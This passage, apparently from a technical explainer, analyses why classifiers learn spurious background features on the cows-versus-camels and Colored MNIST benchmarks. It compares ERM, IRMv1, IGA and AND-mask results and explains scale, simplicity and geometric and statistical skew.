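In the first environment, g is 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.32. The expected error is therefore 0.3 × 0.68 + 0.7 × 0.32 = 0.428, or 42.8%. The same calculation gives 50% for the second environment, where g is 0.5, and 42.2% for the third, where g is 0.696.

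Aubin and colleagues tested four training methods: ERM, IRMv1, Inter-environmental Gradient Alignment (IGA) and AND-mask. IRMv1 is the practical version of *invariant risk minimization* (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues introduced with the camel story. IRM looks for features on which the same classifier is best in every environment. IGA and AND-mask compare gradients, the directions in which each environment's data would push the model's weights. IGA penalises differences between these directions, and AND-mask changes a weight only if most environments would push it the same way. The researchers also trained an "oracle", which is ERM on training data whose background numbers they had shuffled. The table gives errors in per cent on the plain version. The first three rows are calculations and the others are published results.

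| Rule or method | First environment | Second environment | Third environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background-only rule | 42.8 | 50.0 | 42.2 |
| Commoner animal in each environment | 30 | 50 | 30 |
| Random guessing | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| ERM | 40 | 47 | 40 |
| AND-mask | 42 | 49 | 42 |
| IGA | 43 | 50 | 42 |
| IRMv1 | 43 | 50 | 42 |
| Oracle | 0 | 0 | 0 |

To the nearest per cent, IRMv1 and IGA have the same errors as the background-only rule in all three environments. In the scrambled version, all four methods do. The second environment alone would not show this, because a model that had learned nothing would also have a 50% error there. The other two environments have unequal shares of cows and camels, so their errors distinguish the background-only rule from random guessing, which would give 50% everywhere, and from always answering "camel", which would give 30%, 50% and 70%.

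ERM did slightly better than the background-only rule. If all its errors fell on examples where animal and background did not match, it classified about 6% of those correctly, so the animal numbers had a very small influence on its answers.

In the first and third environments, every method had an error above 30%, the error from always naming the more common animal in that environment. This comparison is slightly unfair because naming the more common animal requires knowing which environment an example comes from, and the trained models receive only the ten numbers. Cows and camels are equally common across the three environments combined, so always giving the same answer produces an average error of 50%.

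### The animal rule has the lower training error

The background-only rule misclassifies 500, 300 and 100 training examples in the three environments, a total of 900 out of 30,000, or 3%. The animal rule misclassifies none. A learner that fully minimised its training error would therefore learn the animal rule, even without an invariance penalty or information about environments.

In the earlier example with X₁ and X₂, the wrong rule fitted the training data better than the right one. When every cow stands on grass, both rules fit equally well. Here the rule that the designers want fits better, but the trained models still do not learn it.

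A theorem by Ahuja and colleagues supports this diagnosis. It covers linear classifiers on data in which the animal fully determines the label. Both ERM and IRM succeed if every combination of animal and background values in the test could also have occurred in training, provided that training finds the best solution. Shuffling meets this condition because the training data already contains cows on sand and camels on grass, though fewer of them. The theorem also assumes bounded values, and normally distributed noise is unbounded, but the noise here is so small that the difference hardly matters. Ahuja and colleagues nevertheless list the ten-number problem among those on which ERM and IRM fail. Both did fail in the published runs, but the theorem suggests that the fault lies with those training runs and not with the ERM or IRM objective.

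A simple calculation shows how far training has to go. The models are linear, so they multiply each input by a weight, add the results, and convert the total z into a probability of "cow", 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Training minimises the cross-entropy, a penalty for giving the correct label a low probability. Suppose for simplicity that all five animal inputs have weight a, all five background inputs have weight b, and there is no noise. The total is 0.05a + 5b for a cow on grass and 0.05a − 5b for a cow on sand, so the model gets the cow on sand right only if a is more than 100 times b.

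With no weight on the animal, the best b is about 0.7, which gives the correct label a probability of 97% when animal and background match. The cross-entropy is then 0.135 per example. A model that used only the animal would need an a of about 39 to reach the same loss, and its loss would keep falling as a grew. If a rises gradually and b always takes the best value for the current a, the model starts to classify the mismatched examples correctly when a passes about 42. Until then, its training loss can keep falling while it still labels a cow on sand "camel".

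Aubin and colleagues give much the same explanation, that using only the animal numbers requires large weights, which are hard to reach by gradient descent and which most forms of regularisation discourage. They add that with many inputs, the background alone may fit the training data perfectly, so a penalty based on training error would not discourage relying on it. This second explanation cannot apply to the version they tested, because the noise in the background is unrelated to the animal, so five background numbers cannot account for 900 mismatched examples out of 30,000.

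The oracle's zero error shows that the same kind of model can learn the animal from the same number of examples. It does not show that training can reach large weights, because when the background is useless, b stays close to zero and even a small value of a is enough for the right answer.

The difficulty also depends heavily on the factor of 100 between the two sets of numbers, which the designers chose rather than measured from photographs. In the plain version, dividing each input by its standard deviation, a routine step before training, would put the animal and the background on the same scale. The threshold for a would fall from about 42 to about 0.4, and ERM should then have little trouble. The scrambled version would remain difficult because each of its inputs mixes animal and background.

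### Twenty settings, ten thousand steps

For each method, the researchers drew 20 random combinations of *hyperparameters*, settings chosen before training, such as learning rate and penalty strength. They trained a model with each combination for 10,000 steps, using all the training data at every step. Of the 20 models, they kept the one with the lowest error on the validation data and measured its error on the shuffled test. They repeated the whole procedure 50 times with newly generated data.

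The validation data come from the same recipe as the training data, with no shuffling, so the match rates are still 95%, 97% and 99%. Averaged over the environments, 97% of validation examples have the usual background and 3% do not. In the shuffled test, the shares are about 55% and 45%. The two errors are therefore

validation error = 0.97 × (error on matched examples) + 0.03 × (error on mismatched examples)

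test error = 0.55 × (error on matched examples) + 0.45 × (error on mismatched examples).

One percentage point of error on matched examples adds as much to the validation error as 32 points on mismatched ones. Suppose one candidate ignores the background but gets one animal in ten wrong, while another follows the background-only rule. The first has an error of 10% on both validation and test. The second has an error of 3% on validation and 45% on test, and the procedure selects it because its validation error is lower. The procedure will likewise reject any setting that weakens a model's reliance on the background, unless the model already classifies animals almost perfectly.

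Still, the selection cannot be the main reason for the published result. A model that classified all four kinds of example correctly would have had zero validation error, beating the background-only rule. ERM's test errors varied by only about one percentage point over the 50 repeats, so almost none of its thousand training runs can have produced such a model. Better selection could have improved the result only by finding partly successful models, if there were any.

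Choosing hyperparameters on data like the training data does much more harm when the labels are noisy. In the coloured-digit test from the original IRM paper, the task is to tell low digits from high ones, and a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong. A classifier that read every digit correctly would agree with only 75% of the labels, while colour agrees with 80% and 90% of them in the two training environments. Validation data like the training data therefore favour colour over even a perfect rule based on shape. In the test data, colour agrees with only 10% of the labels. When Ahuja and colleagues chose hyperparameters on data like the training data, every method they tried had a test accuracy between 16% and 19%. When they chose on data like the test data, ERM stayed at about 17%, but IRM rose to 67%. This conflict doesn't arise in the ten-number cows-and-camels task, because the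 animal rule is also the best rule on the validation data.

### Longer training and other reruns

If the weights had not grown enough, more training steps should help. In *When can we formulate the Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem as an invariance problem?*, Koyama and Yamaguchi (2020) reran the problem with the published code but trained for 50,000 steps instead of 10,000. Ahuja and colleagues had also rerun it, with the original protocol. The table gives errors averaged over the three environments.

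| Run | ERM, plain | ERM, scrambled | IRMv1, plain | IRMv1, scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 10,000 steps | 42% | 45% | 45% | 45% |
| Rerun with the original protocol | 42% | 45% | 45% | 45% |
| Rerun with 50,000 steps | 2% | 8% | 46% | 45% |

With five times as many steps, ordinary training (ERM) almost solves the problem. This is hard to reconcile with Aubin and colleagues' statement that ERM absorbs the spurious correlation in all their datasets, unless the statement is limited to the first 10,000 steps. IRMv1 did not improve at all and ended up far behind ERM, even though the camel example was meant to make the case for IRMv1 over ERM.

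A rough calculation shows why a factor of five could matter so much. The experiments used Adam, a common variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight. Adam usually moves a weight by no more than about the learning rate at each step. At a learning rate of 0.001, a weight can therefore move about 10 in 10,000 steps and about 50 in 50,000, and the threshold of 42 lies between the two. This fits the results, but it is only an illustration because the search tried many settings.

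Adam probably also explains why ERM did better on the plain version. It adapts the step size for each weight separately, so the animal's weights can grow even though their inputs are tiny. After scrambling, the large background numbers dominate every input, and no weight applies to the animal alone.

Koyama and Yamaguchi also changed the random seeds, but the longer training is the only reported change that could plausibly explain why ERM's error fell from 42% to 2%. The cause is less clear for IGA, their own method. Its error fell to zero on both versions, but they had also chosen a new range for its penalty strength and trained an additional parameter. They think the longer training and the additional parameter both contributed.

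More environments also helped. With 50,000 steps, ERM's error on the scrambled version was 3% with five environments, 2% with seven and zero with ten. A simpler explanation than the diversity of the environments is that ERM sees more mismatched examples. Each additional environment has a random match rate between 90% and 100%, so the average share of mismatched examples rises from 3% with three environments to about 4.4% with ten, and their expected number rises from 900 to 4,400. Extra environments helped ERM less under the original protocol. With six environments, Ahuja and colleagues measured errors of 37% on the plain version and 46% on the scrambled one.

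De Bartolomeis, Orvieto and Parascandolo (2022), in *Enhancing Unit-Tests for Invariance Discovery*, similarly found that established algorithms can already solve one of the problems in the set with better hyperparameters alone. Their abstract does not name the problem. Koyama and Yamaguchi's result makes cows versus camels a plausible candidate, but that is not enough to count the finding as a second solution of the problem. De Bartolomeis and colleagues then proposed a harder set of tests, on which AND-mask did best within the limits of their search. Orvieto and Parascandolo had helped develop AND-mask, so a comparison by another group would carry more weight.

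Even so, the original training procedure remained a reference point. In *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery*, Wang, Balasubramaniam and colleagues (2023) took their baselines from the published implementations and reported that their method clearly outperformed them and matched the oracle with only a few environments. A large lead over ERM on this problem is weak evidence for a new method unless ERM has trained for enough steps to reach the solution that minimizes its objective.

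### Shuffled and reversed tests

Shuffling is one of two common ways to break the link between animal and background. The other is to reverse the link, so that most cows stand on sand and most camels on grass. The coloured-digit test does this with colour. The table shows the error of various rules under both kinds of test, using the second environment's settings. The match rate is 97% in training, 50% after shuffling and 3% after reversal.

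| Rule | Training data | Shuffled test | Reversed test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal rule | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Background-only rule | 3% | 50% | 97% |
| Background-only rule with its answers swapped | 97% | 50% | 3% |
| Random guessing | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Background in one example out of five, animal in the rest | 0.6% | 10% | 19.4% |

A shuffled test measures how well a model does when the background contains no information about the label. Comparing the model's error on shuffled and unshuffled data shows how much its accuracy depended on the background. Statisticians call this procedure *permutation importance* and use it to measure how much a model depends on any one of its inputs. A reversed test measures how well the model does when the background is informative but points to the wrong label.

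The reversed test is better than a shuffled test at revealing that a model has learned the background. An error of 50% on a shuffled test with equal numbers of cows and camels could come from guessing, but guessing is very unlikely to produce an error of 97% on the reversed test. On the coloured digits, for example, ERM's accuracy of about 17% is far below the 50% expected from guessing between two classes, so the model must have been using the colour.

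A reversed test, however, can reward a model for using the background. The third rule in the table is useless in training and ignores the animal, yet it is right on 97% of the reversed test. Ordinary training would not produce this rule, but choosing hyperparameters on reversed data could produce a model that leans slightly towards it. On a shuffled test, relying on the background in either direction brings no gain. As the last row shows, reversal also overstates how much accuracy a model that partly relies on the background would lose if the link between animal and background only weakened.

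Neither test can show that a model ignores the background altogether. Suppose a trained model has a weight of 100 on each animal number and 0.1 on each background number. The animal then contributes about 5 to the total and the background about 0.5, so the model gives the right answer for practically every cow on sand and would pass both tests without a mistake. Aubin and colleagues' claim that only predictors that ignore the background will achieve the minimal error on the shuffled test is therefore not strictly true of cows versus camels. Ahuja and colleagues make the same point with a simpler version that has one animal number and one background number, where every rule that gives the animal the larger weight has zero error. They also prove that the remaining background weight does matter when the test contains background values outside the range seen in training. With the weights above,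 sand numbers 20 times their usual size would contribute 10 to the total in the wrong direction, and the model would answer "camel" for a cow.

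## Why training picks the background when the animal would do

The size of the numbers explains much of the failure on the ten-number dataset. Photographs have no such built-in difference, and classifiers trained on them still rely on the background, so there must be other causes. The background may be easier to compute than the animal. The mismatched pictures may also be too few to make the animal worth learning properly, or training may pick up the background early and lose it very slowly.

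### The size of the numbers

In this example, the classifier has two inputs, an animal number and a background number. Cows and camels are equally common, and the match rate is 95%. The background number is 1 for grass and −1 for sand, and the label is 1 for a cow and −1 for a camel. If both weights start at zero, the first step of gradient descent makes each weight proportional to the average of label times input. This average is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 for the background. For the animal, it equals the size of the animal number, because its sign always matches the label. Each input contributes its weight times its size to the score. The learning rate multiplies both weights, so only the ratios in the table matter.

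| First step from zero | Weights, animal to background | Contributions to the score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent, sizes 0.01 and 1 | 0.01 to 0.9 | 0.0001 to 0.9 |
| Plain gradient descent, equal sizes | 1 to 0.9 | 1 to 0.9 |
| Adam, sizes 0.01 and 1 | 1 to 1 | 0.01 to 1 |

Under plain gradient descent, an input's size affects its contribution twice, because a small input gets a small weight, which then multiplies the small input. The background therefore contributes 9,000 times as much as the animal. If the two inputs are the same size, the animal contributes more from the first step, and the model already classifies a cow on sand correctly. Adam moves both weights by the same amount, which reduces the background's contribution to about 100 times the animal's, but the background still decides every answer.

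This explanation fits the ten-number dataset well, including the fact that ordinary training succeeds with five times as many steps. But it seems to conflict with a result that Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) report in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*. They distinguish a feature's *predictivity*, how reliably it indicates the label, from its *availability*, how easily a model can extract and use it. They generated data from two features, enlarged one of them, and compared trained models with the statistically best classifier. Linear models relied on the enlarged feature barely more than the best classifier did.

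The results probably differ because both of their features were noisy. The best weights are then finite, and a linear model trained for long enough will reach them at any scale, because a larger weight makes up for a smaller input. In the ten-number dataset, the animal determines the label, so its weight can keep growing and the result depends on when training stops. Scale therefore affects how soon a linear model learns to use the animal, not whether it does.

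Networks with a nonlinear hidden layer did show a lasting bias towards the enlarged feature, and the bias grew with depth. Using several approximations, Hermann and colleagues also derived a rule for wide two-layer networks. The network relies more on the feature with the larger product aμ, where a is the feature's scale and μ is the distance of its class averages from zero, in standard deviations. A predictivity of 99% corresponds to a μ of 2.33, and one of 95% to a μ of 1.64. By this rule, the network relies more on a background that is 95% predictive than on an animal that is 99% predictive once the background's scale is more than about 1.4 times the animal's.

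In a photograph, the pixels of a cow have the same range of values as the pixels of grass, so the closest equivalent of scale is area. Hermann and colleagues tested the effect of area with images of a coloured circle and a coloured square, where the colour of each shape helped predict the label. ResNet-18 relied more on the larger shape's colour, even when that colour was the less reliable predictor. They then trained the same network on pictures from Waterbirds, in which the bird predicted the label 99% of the time. As they made the background more predictive, accuracy on pictures with mismatched birds and backgrounds fell much faster than it would have for the best possible classifier. Enlarging the bird, removing patches of background or taking out the background's colour all raised accuracy on these pictures. The two changes to the background are better evidence that the background itself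 was reducing the network's reliance on the bird, because enlarging the bird also makes it easier to see.

### Easier features

Training may also favor a feature because it takes less computation. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measured this by counting the straight pieces in the boundary needed to separate the classes using that feature. A feature that is positive for every cow and negative for every camel needs one piece, while a feature whose values alternate between cows and camels in seven bands needs six.

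One of their datasets closely resembles cows and camels with a match rate of 95%. A simple number gives the right label 95% of the time, and each of many seven-band numbers gives it every time. Small networks trained on these data scored about 95% on new examples. When the researchers shuffled the simple number among the examples, accuracy fell to 50%, so the networks were not using the seven-band numbers. The same kind of network reached 100% when the researchers left the simple number out of the data. The first networks had scored between 98% and 100% on their training examples, more than the simple number alone allows, so they had presumably memorised the exceptions one by one instead of learning the rule that covers them.

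Shah and colleagues found the same preference in images that put a handwritten digit above a small photograph. A zero always came with a car, and a one with a truck. Four standard image networks, including ResNet-50, classified these images perfectly using only the digit, and swapping the photographs did not change their answers. GoogLeNet reached 95.4% accuracy on the photographs alone, so cars and trucks were not too hard to tell apart. But the digit matched the label in every training image, so this experiment is like a training set in which every cow stands on grass.

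Grass is not necessarily simpler than a cow in this sense. Shah and colleagues only hypothesise that the spurious features found in practice are simple. Some support comes from *What shapes feature representations?* by Hermann and Lampinen (2020). They fed images of coloured, textured shapes to untrained networks and fitted a linear classifier to the output of the upper layers. Colour was the easiest property to read, followed by shape and then texture. When two properties predicted the label equally well, training favoured them in the same order. Grass and sand differ in colour, which would give them an advantage over the shape of an animal. If they differed only in texture, the animal's shape would have the advantage.

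Hermann and Lampinen also set an easy feature against a harder but more reliable one, using lists of 32 zeros and ones. A single linear layer could extract the easy feature. The hard one required an exclusive-or (XOR), which tests whether two inputs differ and can't be computed by a linear layer. The hard feature agreed with the label 90% of the time. The network relied on it when the easy feature predicted the label poorly, but relied on the easy feature instead when that feature agreed with the label 80% of the time.

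In their images, however, training always made the intended feature easier to read when it predicted the label perfectly and a second feature only partly matched the label. The second feature usually became harder to read or stayed the same, and it became slightly easier to read only when the match reached 90%. An easy but imperfect background therefore does not necessarily stop a classifier from learning to use a perfectly reliable animal.

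All these experiments use artificial features. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that earlier work used such data because it lacked a rigorous definition of a feature, and they supply one for networks with one hidden layer. Availability is even harder to define, as *Sometimes less is more* (2026) acknowledges. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) measures it on realistic data by how well a feature aligns with the directions in which a network learns fastest. This measure is useful for prediction, but it makes the claim that networks learn available features first nearly true by definition. Counting cuts or reading features from an untrained network avoids this circularity because neither depends on the outcome of training.

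### Five constraints and four points

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, designed a class of tasks to test whether training can still pick the background when scale and simplicity are removed as causes. In these tasks, a linear rule based on the animal alone is always right. Five constraints each rule out one of the more obvious reasons for failure.

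| Constraint | Meaning for cows and camels | Failure it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| The invariant feature is fully predictive | The animal always settles the label | The background adds information that a blurred animal lacks |
| The invariant feature has the same distribution everywhere | Animals are equally easy to recognise in every country | Test animals are harder to recognise than any in training |
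| The two features are independent, given the label | Among camels, shape and background are unrelated | A pattern that combines shape and background fits better than shape alone |
| The spurious feature has two values in training | The ground is either grass or sand | Many weak background clues add up to a perfect one |
| The two features occupy separate inputs | No input mixes animal and background | A model cannot use the animal without taking in some background |

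The last constraint also allows the inputs to be rotated, since the training methods in the paper give equivalent results on rotated inputs. The smallest task that meets all five constraints has one animal number, equal to the label, and one background number, which is B for grass and −B for sand. The table shows the task's four points as they would lie on a graph, with the share of the training data at each.

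| | Animal number −1 | Animal number +1 |
|---|---|---|
| Background number +B | Camel on grass, (1 − p)/2 | Cow on grass, p/2 |
| Background number −B | Camel on sand, p/2 | Cow on sand, (1 − p)/2 |

A *maximum-margin classifier* draws the boundary so that the nearest training points are as far from it as possible. Here it draws a vertical line between the two columns, which leaves all four points at a distance of 1. Tilting the line would bring two of the points closer, so the classifier gives the background no weight. The match rate doesn't matter as long as each of the four points occurs at least once. Under suitable conditions, gradient descent on a linear model approaches this classifier if it runs forever, so ordinary training should end up with the animal rule.

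Yet a maximum-margin classifier did fail when Nagarajan and colleagues gave it realistic data that met the same constraints. They split handwritten digits into two classes, 0–4 and 5–9, and used a fixed random transformation to turn each image into 50,000 numbers, so that a linear rule could separate the classes. They then added one background number, 100 or −100, whose size was about a tenth of the norm of the vector describing the digit. In the test images, the background always matched the wrong class. Test accuracy fell steadily as they raised the share of training images with a matching background from 50% to 100%. The background was neither larger nor simpler than the digit, and when that share was below 100%, it was also a less reliable guide to the class.

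### Geometric skew

The four-point dataset leaves out the variation among animals. Some cows are easy to recognise and others are faint, and a larger dataset is likely to contain fainter ones. A linear classifier needs larger weights to give a faint animal a safe score, so the required weights tend to grow with the size of the dataset. Nagarajan and colleagues confirmed this growth for digits and for photographs from CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. They suspect, but do not prove, that rare, difficult examples cause it.

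A small invented example shows why this favours the background. The animal number is 1 for clear cows, 0.2 for faint cows, −1 for clear camels and −0.2 for faint camels. The background number is 1 for grass and −1 for sand. There are so few mismatched pictures that none shows a faint animal. The maximum-margin classifier uses the smallest weights that give every training cow a score of at least 1 and every training camel −1 or less.

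| Picture | Animal number | Background number | Score with animal weight 5 | Score with animal weight 1.67, background weight 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear cow on grass | 1 | 1 | 5 | 2.33 |
| Faint cow on grass | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Clear cow on sand | 1 | −1 | 5 | 1 |
| Faint cow on sand, only in the test | 0.2 | −1 | 1 | −0.33 |

Both rules classify all the training pictures correctly. The animal rule needs a weight of 5 to deal with the faint cow on grass. The mixed rule also uses the grass as evidence for that cow, so its two weights have a combined length of only 1.8. Training picks the mixed rule because its weights are smaller, and that rule misclassifies a faint cow on sand as a camel.

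Nagarajan and colleagues call this difference in required weights a *geometric skew*. Let r be the length of the animal weights needed for the mismatched pictures alone, divided by the length needed for all the pictures. For a background number of 1 or −1, and leaving out some small terms, their theorem says that the background weight w satisfies

1 − 2√r ≤ w ≤ 1/r − 1.

If the mismatched pictures are nearly as demanding as the whole set, with r = 0.9, the background weight w cannot exceed 0.11. If they are far less demanding, with r = 0.01, w must be at least 0.8. Moving a cow from grass to sand then lowers its score by 2w, or at least 1.6, so any cow that scored close to 1 gets the wrong label. The researchers acknowledge that the bounds are loose. In the invented example, r is 0.2 and w is 0.67, but the theorem only places w between 0.11 and 4.

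The ten-number dataset has little of this skew. Before scaling, the faintest of its 900 mismatched examples should have an animal sum of about 2.7, compared with about 2.2 for the faintest of all 30,000 examples. Fitting the 900 is therefore nearly as demanding as fitting all 30,000. The skew should matter more for photographs, where animals vary much more and a dataset may contain only a few dozen mismatched pictures.

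The clearest figures come from a dataset without images. Nagarajan and colleagues took records of people's habits and physical condition, labelled by level of obesity, and selected training records so that using public transport was linked to one of the two classes. The link held for 581 records and failed for 10. A maximum-margin classifier trained on this selection correctly classified 99.5% of the test records that followed the link and 57.2% of those that broke it. The same kind of classifier made no mistakes on the test when trained on the records before selection.

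The experiments on neural networks are less direct. In one, researchers drew coloured lines across CIFAR-10 photographs, using a different colour pattern for each of the ten classes. Half of the training pictures had the pattern for their own class, and the rest had one of the other nine. The accuracy of a ResNet trained on these pictures fell by at least 10 percentage points when the patterns in the test pictures were unrelated to class.

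In another experiment, Nagarajan and colleagues tinted 99.9% of a set of cat and dog photographs blue and the remaining 0.1%, about 20 pictures, green, with no relation between colour and label. A ResNet's accuracy fell by at least 20 points on a test with only green pictures. They trace this to a hidden correlation between the label and the difference between the two colour channels. This difference separates cats from dogs in blue pictures, but its relation to the label is reversed in green ones. The drop was smaller when a tenth of the training pictures were green. A classifier can thus depend on how most of its training pictures look, even if nobody looking at them would notice a link with the label.

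Researchers cannot compute a maximum-margin boundary for these networks, so Nagarajan and colleagues instead measured how far the weights moved during training. For CIFAR-10, this distance grew with dataset size under plain gradient descent with a fixed learning rate, but levelled off under Adam with a falling learning rate. They attribute the levelling off to the falling rate, which is plausible. But many people train networks this way, and for those networks the theorem is only an analogy.

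*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) studies a two-feature problem in which the invariant feature always keeps a fixed minimum distance from the boundary. It shows that with more samples, the mismatched group comes to include examples at that distance, and the geometric skew disappears. Collecting more pictures at the same match rate may therefore help, provided there is a limit to how faint the animals get.

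### Statistical skew

Even without a geometric skew, gradient descent may stop long before it reaches the maximum-margin classifier. On the four-point dataset with B = 1, Nagarajan and colleagues solved the whole course of training for a linear model with an exponential loss, a close relative of the cross-entropy. Let t be training time, roughly the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. Then

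animal weight + background weight = ln(1 + 2pt)

animal weight − background weight = ln(1 + 2(1 − p)t).

The table gives the results for a match rate of 95%.

| Training time t | Animal weight | Background weight | Background as a share of animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 84% |
| 10 | 1.84 | 1.15 | 62% |
| 100 | 3.83 | 1.43 | 37% |
| 10,000 | 8.38 | 1.47 | 18% |
| 1,000,000 | 12.99 | 1.47 | 11% |

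The background gains most of its weight early, when every example has about the same loss and the matched ones outnumber the others by 19 to 1. As the scores improve, the losses shrink and so do the weight updates. The background weight never falls, so its influence fades only as the animal weight grows. That growth is logarithmic, so each further reduction takes many times longer than the one before. Nagarajan and colleagues call this a *statistical skew*. Their general theorem shows that, for any dataset in their class without a geometric skew, the background's share of the score shrinks in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is training time, multiplied by a factor that is zero at a match rate of 50% and grows without limit as the rate approaches 100%.

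In this table the animal weight is always larger, so the model classifies all four points correctly throughout. A difference in scale makes the delay much worse. If the animal number is 0.01 instead of 1, the background weight quickly reaches 1.47 while the animal has hardly begun to contribute. By the same equations, the model does not classify a cow on sand correctly until t is about 77,000. This combination of causes best describes the ten-number dataset under plain gradient descent.

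The researchers isolated the effect of statistical skew in neural networks by copying training images, which changes how often each image appears but not the geometry of the data. They made two versions of each of 30,000 handwritten digits, one with a matching background and one with a mismatched background, for a control set of 60,000 images. For the skewed set, they repeated the matched images until these outnumbered the mismatched ones by 10 to 1, for a total of 330,000. Both sets contain every digit on both backgrounds, so the skewed set has as many distinct digits to learn from as the control set. The network trained on the skewed set still lost more accuracy than the control network when the researchers changed the strength of the background or its link with the label.

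A version with CIFAR-10 gave the same result. It began with ten copies of each of 5,000 photographs, with different coloured lines on each copy, and added 405,000 repeats of the matching copies. This time the network trained on the control set was not fully robust either, although that set had neither skew. Nagarajan and colleagues suspect other causes specific to how neural networks learn. Their proof that failure requires one of the two skews holds only for linear models on tasks within the five constraints.

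The right remedy depends on the type of skew. Showing the mismatched pictures more often removes a statistical skew but not a geometric one, because repeating a picture of a clear cow on sand does not add a picture of a faint one. For a geometric skew, the researchers suggest demanding higher scores on mismatched pictures, which first have to be identified. For a statistical skew, they also recommend weight decay, a penalty on large weights, because it helps training approach the maximum-margin classifier faster. On the ten-number dataset, the same penalty could easily do harm, since the animal rule there depends on large weights.

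### Which feature comes first

Linear models cannot show how a network builds the features it uses, but recent theory has begun to. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, study a two-layer network whose intended feature is an XOR of two inputs, while a third input alone serves as the shortcut. At first both features grow at a similar relative rate, but the shortcut starts with a large advantage and soon determines almost every answer. Since these answers are right on most examples, the training steps become small and the intended feature then hardly grows. The network ends up nearly 100% accurate on matched examples and nearly 0% accurate on mismatched ones, even though the same amount of training would have been enough to learn the XOR without the shortcut.

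This proof requires the share of mismatched examples to shrink towards zero as the number of inputs grows, so it does not directly cover a fixed match rate of 95%. When LaBonte and Muthukumar simulated larger fixed shares, the network did learn the XOR later in training. By then the shortcut had grown too strong for the mismatched examples, and its weights shrank, which let the XOR develop. Some neurons then carried the XOR and others the shortcut, which never disappeared. By their formula for a single idealised neuron, an intended feature that starts with a weight of 0.01 takes about 22 times as long to overtake the shortcut when the mismatched share is 0.1% as when it is 5%.

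Networks appear to learn the background before the animal on photographs too. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) tracked a network's outputs during training on Waterbirds and found that the part driven by the background settled much faster than the part driven by the bird. It also proves, for a simplified model, that the spurious feature leads early in training if its strength multiplied by 2α − 1 exceeds the strength of the intended feature. If α is the match rate, this factor is 0.9 at a 95% match, as in the first-step calculation, so the background needs to be only about 11% stronger than the animal to lead.

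A shortcut's early lead may not last, and the training method affects how long it does. The theorem on statistical skew assumes infinitely small steps, whereas *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) followed individual neurons in a network trained on coloured digits with a high learning rate. The neurons' reliance on colour built up, then dropped abruptly after a single large update, probably caused by mismatched examples that the network had got wrong. The optimiser matters too. In *The Rich and the Simple* (2025), a three-layer network trained with Adam relied more on a complex intended feature and less on a simple spurious one than the same network trained with plain stochastic gradient descent, even at the same training loss. Both results come from small networks and artificial shortcuts, so they don't show which settings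 would work for cows and camels in photographs.

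## Why invariance training does not solve the task it was introduced with

Scale, simplicity and skew affect how training arrives at a rule. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) instead changes which rule counts as best, using the differences between environments that ordinary training (ERM) discards. Arjovsky and colleagues introduced IRM with the story of the cows and camels, but they showed its success on coloured digits. Much of IRM's trouble with cows and camels arises because the background adds no information about the label when the animal is clearly visible, whereas colour in the digit task contains information about the label that the digit lacks.

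### One classifier for every environment

IRM divides a model into two functions. The first, Φ, turns a picture into features, and the second, w, turns the features into an answer. Let Rᵉ(w ∘ Φ) be the expected error of the whole model in environment e. The method is then to

minimise Σₑ Rᵉ(w ∘ Φ) over Φ and w,

subject to Rᵉ(w ∘ Φ) ≤ Rᵉ(v ∘ Φ) for every classifier v and every training environment e.

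The first line alone would be ERM. The second requires w to be the best classifier for the features Φ keeps in each environment separately. This rules out a Φ that keeps only the type of ground, because in the earlier example cows made up 80% of the animals on grass in country A and 90% in country B, so no single estimate is best in both. If Φ keeps only a clear view of the animal, the same w is best in every environment.

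Solving this problem directly is hard, because checking a single Φ means finding the best classifier for it in every environment. IRMv1, the practical version, replaces the constraint with a penalty. The obvious choice would be the distance between w and the best classifier in each environment, but this measure misbehaves. If Φ shrinks the background almost to zero, the best classifier makes up for it with an enormous weight, so the distance jumps at exactly the point where the background disappears. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore used the slope of the error with respect to w, which is zero when w is best. They also fixed w at the number 1. Otherwise, training could reduce the penalty by making the features smaller and w larger, without changing any answer. IRMv1 is then to

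minimise Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · (slope of Rᵉ(w · Φ) at w = 1)² ] over Φ.

Here Φ gives the final score. The slope measures how much the error in an environment would change if all the scores were slightly larger or smaller. The number λ sets the weight of the penalty, and at λ = 0 the method is the same as ERM.

In the earlier example, X₁ is a cause of Y and X₂ is an effect of Y. The best weight on X₂ is 0.952 in the first environment and 0.976 in the second. The rule that predicts Y as 0.952 times X₂ therefore has zero slope in the first environment, but its slope in the second is −1.81, which gives a penalty of 3.29 when squared. The rule that uses X₁ alone has zero slope in both, but its squared errors add up to 30, compared with about 2 for the X₂ rule. The X₁ rule therefore has the lower IRMv1 objective only if λ is more than about 8.5.

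### Coloured digits

The demonstration that made IRM's name uses Colored MNIST, the coloured-digit test mentioned earlier. The recipe has three steps.

1. Give each image a preliminary label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
2. Flip this label with a probability of 25%. The result is the final label.
3. Choose red for label 1 and green for label 0, then swap the colour with a probability that depends on the environment.

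| | First training environment | Second training environment | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit disagrees with the label | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Colour disagrees with the label | 20% | 10% | 90% |

Arjovsky and colleagues trained small networks on the two training environments and reported these accuracies, in per cent.

| Model | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4 | 17.1 |
| IRMv1 | 70.8 | 66.9 |
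| ERM on grey images, which contain no colour | 73.5 | 73.0 |
| Best possible rule based on the digit alone | 75 | 75 |
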